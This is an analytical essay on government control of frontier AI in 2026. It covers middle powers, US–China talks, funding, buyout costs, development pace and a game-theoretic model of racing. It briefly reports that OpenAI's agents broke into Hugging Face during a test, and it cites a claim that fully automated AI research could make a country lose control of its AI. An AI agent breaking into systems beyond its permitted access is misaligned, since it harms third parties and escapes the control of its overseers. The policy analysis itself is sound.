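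The Commission described the gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". The comparison is loose, because CERN's members build shared machines for experiments that none of them could run alone, whereas a gigafactory would divide its chips among users with separate projects. Researchers who want a CERN for AI usually mean a laboratory with its own staff and research programme. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated in 2024 that such a laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. RAISE is the closest thing to it that the EU has adopted, and its pilot budget is less than 0.5% of that estimate.

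### Middle powers after the shutdown

In this debate, a middle power is a country with money and skilled researchers but no frontier AI company. The policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) described the dilemma of middle powers in *The Moonshot*, on the weekend that Fable 5 went offline. He thinks the American government acted for reasons of domestic cybersecurity and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. In his view, some foreign protests and attempts to negotiate were therefore based on the mistaken belief that the decision was about other countries.

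Leicht's case for a state-backed frontier effort has two premises. One is that no ally can rely on American frontier AI while an unpredictable president controls access to it and Congress does little to restrain him. The other is that the best systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage over countries with slightly worse ones. If both are true, a country without a frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one, so it should build its own whatever the cost.

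Leicht accepts the logic but doubts the premises. He thinks a model a few months behind the frontier may be good enough, and that the United States may prove more reliable than it looked in June. Today's methods may also reach a limit, he argues, which would let countries with other approaches catch up. He still prefers that middle powers negotiate access, use AI well and make American companies depend on them in turn. But he thinks the evidence has been moving towards the worst case, and that sceptics like him dismissed a public project too quickly.

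He also thinks most talk of sovereign AI is not serious. He says EU institutions announce great ambitions and then fund basic research that would produce results too late. He argues that a real attempt would need several governments, because no middle power could pay for it alone and private investors there could not make up the difference. He adds that companies also struggle to make a business of being second best, and notes that xAI was renting computing power to its rival Anthropic.

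Leicht expects the United States to resist such a project, perhaps by threatening trade or military cooperation. Belfield's allied partnership avoids this problem by putting the United States in charge, but Leicht's coalition is meant to reduce dependence on it. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea could contribute a lot, including researchers and a strong position in chip supply, but they depend on American security guarantees. The American government could also draw members away one by one, for example by offering Britain new data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, so that leaving would be expensive.

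The price is the main reason to doubt that governments will do this. Anthropic's reported computing commitments average about $52 billion a year over the next decade, roughly a quarter of the EU's annual budget. The June shutdown lasted 18 days and left Anthropic's other models running. One short interruption does not justify spending on that scale, although a country that had put a frontier model into its hospitals and armed forces would suffer much more from another.

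Open-weight models are a cheaper form of insurance, because nobody can switch off a copy that a government runs on its own computers. The best ones trail the leading closed models by only a few months, though many of them are Chinese, which worries security officials. If Leicht's second premise is wrong, open-weight models may be all that most countries need.

Some middle powers already fund their own models on a small scale. Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025, with open weights and published training data. They trained it with about a fifteenth of the computation that would have triggered the American reporting rule of 2023. South Korea has a more ambitious programme, worth about 530 billion won ($380 million). In August 2025 its government chose five company-led teams, gave them access to chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. The target was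 95% of the performance of leading foreign models.

The United Arab Emirates has tried to secure access through negotiation. In May 2025 it agreed with the Trump administration to host a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the users, and promised to invest in American data centres. Such an agreement gives American companies something to lose if their government cuts the country off. Japan's share in the Genesis Mission gives it a weaker version of the same protection.

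Trump put this approach in doubt on 20 November 2026, when he said that the United States was "not going to allow our companies to build data centers outside of our country", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also announced penalties for companies that tried. It is unclear whether a formal rule will follow or what would happen to existing sites. Such a rule would make it harder for middle powers to tie American companies to their territory, and Washington would lose one of the incentives Leicht expects it to use against a rival coalition.

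### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 but achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in the United States in September, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The session was part of the two countries' regular trade talks, as a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman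 said in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

This arrangement gives AI the attention of very senior officials, but they also bargain over tariffs and may be tempted to trade chips for promises about safety. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should refuse such a trade. China would have the chips for years, and American officials would find it hard to check whether it was keeping its promises.

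After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it AI and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026".

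It is unclear whether that dialogue took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but United Daily News reported that officials would hold the dialogue separately on 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have said publicly whether the dialogue had happened.

The Shenzhen summit produced statements but no published agreement on AI. Xi called for the two countries to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, but no written statement included this. President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding sounds much broader, but neither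 government has said which decisions it covers or how anyone would check compliance.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but again gave no details. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

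The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says the channel's value depends on who is at each end and on whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash.

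In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several specialists suggested which incidents the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems. The consultant Paul Triolo would include cases where an AI agent gets into a website without permission. He adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that it knows about them and can warn the other. The FRONTIER Act would create this requirement in the United States.

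Bessent also expects the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Abiri (2026) wants them to go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is close enough to the American frontier in AI to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

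## What the shift does to funding

Most governments that want their own frontier model cannot afford one. The American government probably could, since it has paid for projects on that scale before. But the security argument has so far brought little public money into AI. It has had more effect on where AI companies can sell and on the risks their investors take.

### Public and private spending

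In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest $720 billion to $740 billion that year in data centres and other long-lived assets, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In January they had planned about $640 billion.

The two American state projects that people most often compare with AI were smaller. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year. NASA spent about 0.8% of GDP at the height of the Apollo programme. The study's figures imply an economy of about $30.5 trillion, in which those shares come to $122 billion and $244 billion.

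| | Yearly sum | Share of a $30.5 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Four technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo, scaled to today's economy | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Pentagon's own AI infrastructure, requested for fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | 0.01% |
| Federal AI research outside defence, mid-2020s | Roughly $3 billion | 0.01% |

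At $730 billion, the middle of their range, the companies are spending about six times the Manhattan Project's peak ($122 billion) and three times Apollo's ($244 billion). Both peaks are scaled by GDP to reflect the share of national output each project used. The Manhattan Project looks much smaller when adjusted only for inflation, because its total cost was about $2 billion at the time, or $30 billion to $40 billion in today's prices.

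The four companies spend some of their money on things other than AI. Amazon also builds delivery warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it invested in the third quarter. If that share held all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's total would fall outside the cloud business. Excluding that amount, the four companies would still be investing around $650 billion.

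The federal figures depend on what officials count as AI. NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research, counts both projects that are mainly about AI and AI work within other projects. The Pentagon has no single AI budget, so the table shows one new programme, "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". It had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The Pentagon wants all the money to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Unless the outgoing Congress approves it before January, the Democrats will decide. Even if the true federal totals were several times larger, private spending would still far exceed them.

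But the companies are running short of spare cash. Over the 12 months to September, the four had $62 billion left after their investments, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald notes that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter. He still expects the four to invest about $1 trillion in 2027. To keep that up, they may need to borrow more, and a government that considered AI vital to security might then face pressure to help.

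### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how large a model the United States could train by the end of 2027 if it ran a Manhattan Project for AI. They assumed the government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI chips and spend about the same share of GDP as it did on Apollo. They were not recommending or predicting this.

Their first calculation starts with a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. They assume that 80% of it buys hardware, and that a dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, the rate for Nvidia's H100 chip. This improves by 30% a year. The chips then work on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their maximum speed, using a less precise form of arithmetic that doubles the number of operations:

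0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

As a check, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project could use nearly all the AI chips in the United States. That gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline estimate, 2 × 10^29 FLOP, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times the compute of the largest run they knew of at the time.

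The chips would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority for equipment. The plants might cost only about $8 billion, so money for power would not be a serious problem.

This power estimate looks low. It appears to assume that chips working at 40% of their maximum speed draw 40% of their maximum power, but chips usually draw considerably more than that during training. At full power they would need about 18.5 gigawatts (7.4 ÷ 0.4), more than twice the planned gas capacity. Berg and Ho also acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, that such a large order would raise prices, and that developers need time for smaller test runs before a big one.

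Private spending since then has changed what a national project would contribute. Three years at the Apollo rate would cost $732 billion, about what the four companies are investing in 2026 alone. Their investment is spread across many sites and pays for buildings as well as chips, and much of their compute serves customers. Google puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment. But private companies are already providing the money that Berg and Ho expected the state to bring. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* had estimated that planned private data centres could support training runs of between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, without a national project.

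The government's main contribution today would therefore be to pool the chips. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Pooling would also take chips away from paying customers. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so if a national project took all its compute for 100 days, the company would lose roughly $18 billion in sales. Someone would have to cover that loss, and Berg and Ho's budget doesn't include it.

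### Who pays if demand fails

A government can also help AI companies without running a project. The main methods differ in who loses money if customers never come.

| Method | What the government provides | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Money for research or equipment | Taxpayers |
| Guaranteed purchases | A promise to buy a fixed amount | Taxpayers, up to that amount |
| Loans and guarantees | Cheaper borrowing | Shareholders first, then taxpayers |
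| Equity stakes | Money in return for shares | Taxpayers and other shareholders |
| Permits and power | Faster approval, land, priority for equipment | Developers, and sometimes electricity customers |
| Export promotion | Advocacy, faster licences, financing | Exporters, and taxpayers who financed the sale |

A budget can favour AI while cutting other research. In April 2026 the White House proposed $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy in fiscal 2027, partly to support seven supercomputers, according to Government Executive (2026). Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the same budget would raise defence spending to $1.5 trillion and cut non-defence research by 10%.

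A guaranteed purchase is more useful to a company than an ordinary contract because a bank will lend against it. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies capped spending but guaranteed little of it. Belfield's allied partnership would go further by ordering new chips in advance. Private companies already make such promises to each other. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). These commitments protect data-centre owners at Anthropic's expense if demand for Claude falls. If a government promised to buy the same capacity, taxpayers would take on that risk.

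With loans, taxpayers usually lose money only if the borrower fails. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. Even if Microsoft's data centres needed less power than expected, that contract and Constellation's other income would protect the Treasury.

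When the government owns shares in a company, the public gains if the company does well. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. If Intel went bankrupt, its lenders would be paid before its shareholders, including the government. Trump officials discussed stakes in AI companies in spring 2026, but no deal with OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have followed.

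Faster permits cost the government almost nothing. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for data centres and offer federal land for them. A developer that builds a data centre nobody needs loses its own money. But the local electricity company may have built power lines for the site, and regulators may let it recover the cost from households and other businesses.

### National champions

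The security argument most directly helps AI companies make money through export promotion. The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program encourages companies to sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. The government hopes buyers will then depend on American rather than Chinese technology.

Companies formed groups and submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. The chosen groups receive government support rather than a contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. American officials will market their AI packages abroad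 and give the groups priority for export licences. Mondaq's *U.S. Launches "American AI Exports Program"* lists loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk among the financing on offer. If a foreign government took an American loan to buy a package and then defaulted, taxpayers could lose money even though the AI company had already been paid.

The administration also planned to name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a 15 November Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had restricted Anthropic's models in June, was expected to announce the list. Anthropic would become an official champion abroad while the Pentagon was still allowed to exclude it from contracts at home.

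The government also decides where its champions may sell. On the day it chose the 33 groups, the Commerce Department issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud provider can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. But four days later, Trump said that companies could not build data centres abroad. If that became policy, it would remove much of the American companies' advantage.

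### The price of a buyout

Buying the leading companies would cost far more than any of these methods. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) give different values for the same day, partly because the price moved and partly because some estimates include shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

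Anthropic sold 980 million shares, about 5.8% of the company, which implies a total of 16.9 billion shares. The price ended the first day at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. At that price the company was worth about $1.64 trillion (16.9 billion × $97.17), or roughly $1.7 trillion including employees' rights to future shares.

OpenAI is still private, so it has no daily market price. In October 2025 its employees sold shares at a $500 billion valuation, and the company is probably worth far more now. Even at that valuation, the two companies together would cost more than $2.1 trillion.

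The government would still have to pay for the companies if it seized them, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. Courts usually interpret that as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. If the Treasury borrowed $1.64 trillion at 4% to buy Anthropic, the interest would be about $66 billion a year, nearly 15 times what Los Alamos receives.

An administration might be tempted to lower a company's price before taking it over, for example by banning its best model. Courts generally try to ignore changes in value caused by the takeover itself, but they might struggle to separate those from the effects of a genuine safety measure. A temporary seizure would also cost the government money. It took over the Pewee Coal Company's mine during a labour dispute in the Second World War, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it pay for losses the seizure caused.

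More than a quarter of the money the government spent on buying Anthropic would go to two of the company's competitors, Amazon and Google. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, so their combined share would be worth around $460 billion. The government would also take over the $895 billion in computing commitments, far more than the $518 billion in earlier press reports. It might wait years for a return, since Goldman Sachs analysts do not expect Anthropic to generate more cash than it spends until 2030.

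Contracts cost the government less than ownership because it pays only for what it uses and investors keep funding the rest. The combined ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies was about 0.05% of Anthropic's market value. Even a 10% stake in Anthropic would cost about $164 billion, more than the peak yearly cost of the Manhattan Project in today's economy.

Regulation can cost the government even less. Courts usually require compensation for a restriction only if it destroys nearly all of a property's value or goes unusually far in some other way. The Commerce Department bought nothing when it made Anthropic take two models offline in June. Because the government normally has to pay for ownership but not for regulation, it has a strong financial reason to prefer soft nationalisation.

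### The effect on investors

Supporters of public spending argue that it encourages companies to invest more of their own money. Government research can produce discoveries that companies build on, and it trains people they later hire. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that private capital cannot replace public money for basic research.

There is good evidence for this effect outside AI. The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied defence research in rich countries and found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research by about 5% to 6%. But governments funded a substantial part of the research they studied. In frontier AI, the government's share is so small that a 10% increase would be hard to notice, so their result is weak evidence of how much an extra federal dollar would achieve.

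The 2026 evidence is also limited. Companies' pledges to the Genesis Mission equal about 0.1% of what the four largest technology companies are investing, and some companies might have offered similar help anyway to win customers. The groups in the export programme have had official support for only a few weeks.

The government might encourage more investment in AI if investors expect it to rescue failing companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout. Investors may still doubt that the government would let a leading company fail when it calls AI vital to national security. If so, they may charge AI companies too little interest on loans, and taxpayers would bear a risk that isn't in any budget.

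Critics of state control expect it to discourage investment. A frontier model may lead its competitors for only a few months, so a delayed release can cost its developer much of the profit. Investors also have less reason to fund a model if officials can suddenly ban its sale to foreigners.

Anthropic's listing is the best test so far of how the shift affects funding, because the company had fought the Pentagon and lost two models to export controls earlier in the year. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had projected (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Chipmakers and technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Investors had valued Anthropic at just over $900 billion before the June shutdown, and it was worth much more by its first day of trading.

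This is strong evidence that moderate state control does not scare investors away from a fast-growing AI company. Investors might still have paid even more without that control, since Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier. Some may have feared missing out, as an analyst told The Korea Times. The government had also withdrawn its June restrictions, and a court had blocked its broadest ban on doing business with the company.

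A short shutdown also costs little relative to the company's value. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so losing 18 days of sales would cost about $3.3 billion, or 0.2% of its market value. The government has not tried a permanent ban on selling the company's best models abroad, which would be a much harder test.

Restrictions have had a clearer effect on chip sales. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, and by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about 880,000, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year. The government also wanted a share of the money, so Nvidia's chips had to pass through the United States, where they faced a 25% tariff, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce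 Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which summarises a Washington Post report. In November Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China despite its approvals.

Chinese customers' preference for domestic chips probably explains some of the lost sales. The controls do not appear to have reduced overall investment in the United States, since the four largest technology companies raised their spending plans by about $90 billion between January and October. Investors who turned against AI shares that autumn worried mainly about the cost of data centres and the companies' growing debts.

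Investment can also make state control harder. An opponent of Anthropic's stock market listing argued in Common Dreams that once pension funds and ordinary savers own the company, millions of people will have a financial reason to resist any slowdown. The writer wanted Congress to require AI companies to get a federal licence before selling shares to the public. The licence would carry a power to pause development that computing contracts could not override. Anthropic listed without such a licence. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure" when deciding how fast to train and release models, but the company must still pay about $70 billion towards its computing commitments over the following year.

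## What the shift does to the pace of development

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had put off training its next frontier model from November to January. It wanted the extra time, at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei also asked Congress to limit how fast companies can use AI to build its successors, but the White House still opposes a slowdown. Governments can speed up or slow down development, but most of the effects so far are small or hard to measure.

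### What could speed development up

A government could probably speed up training most by pooling chips. Berg and Ho think this would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so pooling would give a one-time gain equal to about a year of growth.

The benefit of pooling researchers is harder to estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their methods secret, so their staff often solve the same problems separately, and a merged team would duplicate less work. But it would probably try fewer ideas, and some people would leave rather than work for the government. Los Alamos is some evidence that a concentrated team can work quickly, though its scientists had one well-defined goal and were trying to win a war.

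Faster permits help only developers who are waiting for them. xAI said it installed the first 100,000 chips at Colossus in 122 days in 2024, partly by running gas turbines on-site instead of waiting for the grid. A government could hardly have made that much quicker, but it could do more for sites that wait years for a grid connection or large transformers, for example by giving them priority under the Defense Production Act. No good public estimate exists of how much this would speed up frontier progress.

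Fear of a rival can also speed up development by discouraging rules. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that a country races when its AI policy is driven mainly by the goal of getting AGI first. Such a country avoids rules that might slow its own companies and tries to slow its competitors. The paper gives the example of OpenAI, which argued that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. How much this fear adds to the pace is unknown, because the companies also have strong commercial reasons to hurry.

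### What could slow it down

Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance, although it kept training models in the meantime. A state project might also have to wait for its staff to be cleared, since investigations for the highest personal clearances have often taken more than six months. Many good researchers could not get a clearance at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, write that a large fraction of the top researchers at an American AI Manhattan Project would have to be Chinese nationals. Nobody has measured how much slower a frontier team would work without its foreign members.

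Secrecy inside a project can slow it too. Groves wanted scientists to know only what their jobs required, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow open discussion within Los Alamos because people working on different parts of the bomb needed each other's results. AI companies already hide their methods from competitors, and UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. A merged project might therefore lose little speed if its staff could talk freely, but it could lose much more if they were divided into sealed groups.

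Physical protection also takes time. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that burying a data centre deep underground can make construction take three to five times as long, adding several years. Cooling the chips and expanding the site later would also be hard.

A review before release has less effect on development, because a developer can keep working on its next model during the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 order allows. Elon Musk similarly said in September that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public but that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The developer still loses revenue and user feedback when a release is late.

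Founding an institution could cause the longest delay. Los Alamos opened about five months after the Army chose the site, but it had wartime priority. Recent federally funded research centres have taken about 18 months to set up, and a laboratory that built frontier models would also need a large computing cluster.

### A worked example

The following is arithmetic, not a forecast. Groves chose the Los Alamos site on 16 November 1942, and his scientists tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, exactly 32 months later. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, lately rose by about 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, 32 months is worth 37 to 40 points:

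(32 ÷ 12) × 14 ≈ 37, and (32 ÷ 12) × 15 = 40

Epoch AI scored GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. If a laboratory took as long as Los Alamos did, the frontier would move almost as far in that time as it did between those two models.

The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, or roughly 5 points. The table converts several delays into points and compares them with that lead.

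| Delay | Length | Index points | Multiple of the four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | 18 days | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Longest early access under the June order | 30 days | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | 6 weeks | 1.6–1.7 | 0.35 |
| Los Alamos, from choice of site to opening | 5 months | 6 | 1.25 |
| Setting up a recent federally funded research centre | 18 months | 21–23 | 4.5 |
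| A two-year founding period | 24 months | 28–30 | 6 |
| Los Alamos, from choice of site to first test | 32 months | 37–40 | 8 |

Most of these figures are too high because they are based on the assumption that all frontier development stops for the whole period. The June shutdown cut off customers, but OpenAI and Google continued development and Anthropic could keep training other models, so the loss in capability was probably close to zero.

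A two-year founding period would set AI development back only if private work stopped while the government set up its laboratory. In that case, open-weight developers who kept their present pace would catch up after four months and be about 20 months ahead by the end of the two years, a gap of 23 to 25 points on the index. If growth in compute explained all of the index's recent rise, the year saved by pooling chips would be worth 14 to 15 points, about half of the progress lost during the founding period. The real benefit would be smaller, because better training methods also explain part of the rise.

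If the companies kept working during those two years, the country would lose little. But the new laboratory would start 28 to 30 points behind unless a company gave it a recent model.

The calculation also assumes a steady pace of development. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a few weeks might matter far more than they do now.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

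The teams also dislike losing to each other, and enmity, *e*, measures how much. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. If enmity is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

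Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team wins one time in *n*, and in those cases it faces an extra risk of *ε*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

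*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01. This would add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the team's expected payoff, but the added risk of disaster would reduce it by the same amount.

The paper solves the same game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

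| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case here, and so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, as does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Governments that spied on each other's AI projects could therefore increase the danger.

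Merging teams reduces the risk much less if it also makes the remaining teams more hostile. If five teams with an enmity of 0.5 became two with an enmity of 1, the risk would fall from 60% to 50% if no team knew any team's capability, but would stay at about 67% if every team knew all the teams' capabilities.

Nobody has measured enmity or *μ* for actual AI developers, so the percentages are not estimates of real danger. The model also assumes that capability depends on luck, although companies and governments can buy more of it. It has one winner, no theft and no chance to correct a mistake. Readers on the forum LessWrong, in comments collected under *ai arms race*, suggest adding a government regulator and point out that developers may need some kinds of safety to make an AI work well. The Hugging Face break-in supports the second point, because OpenAI lost at least two weeks of some frontier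 training while it repaired its safeguards.

### The argument for being first

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals lack it gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough of a lead to dominate everyone else.
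3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

Supporters add that AGI would bring enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases, and that people should get them as soon as possible. Some argue that researchers need advanced models to learn how to align them, so slowing AI would slow safety research too.

The idea that AGI may be near has been easier to defend since 2025, because the leading companies now say they are close to automating AI research. The claim that a lead would give a country a decisive advantage is more doubtful while leads last only a few months, but automated research might lengthen them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that fully automated research could fit a decade of AI progress into a year. At that rate, a country that started four months before its rival would make the equivalent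 of 40 months of progress at the old pace before the rival began. They also say that a country that automated research at full speed would probably lose control of its AI.

Most American officials would agree that it matters who gains such an advantage, and Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. It is less clear whether China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 review by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for the idea in China's public statements or investment. They also point out that many frontier models were open-weight and that researchers still moved between countries, which would be unlikely in a real race. The public evidence still suggests that China is not racing.

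The two philosophers compare the choices using two payoff tables, combined below. A higher number means a better outcome for a country, but only the order of the numbers matters.

| Country's choice | Case for racing: rival holds back | Case for racing: rival races | Revised: rival holds back | Revised: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

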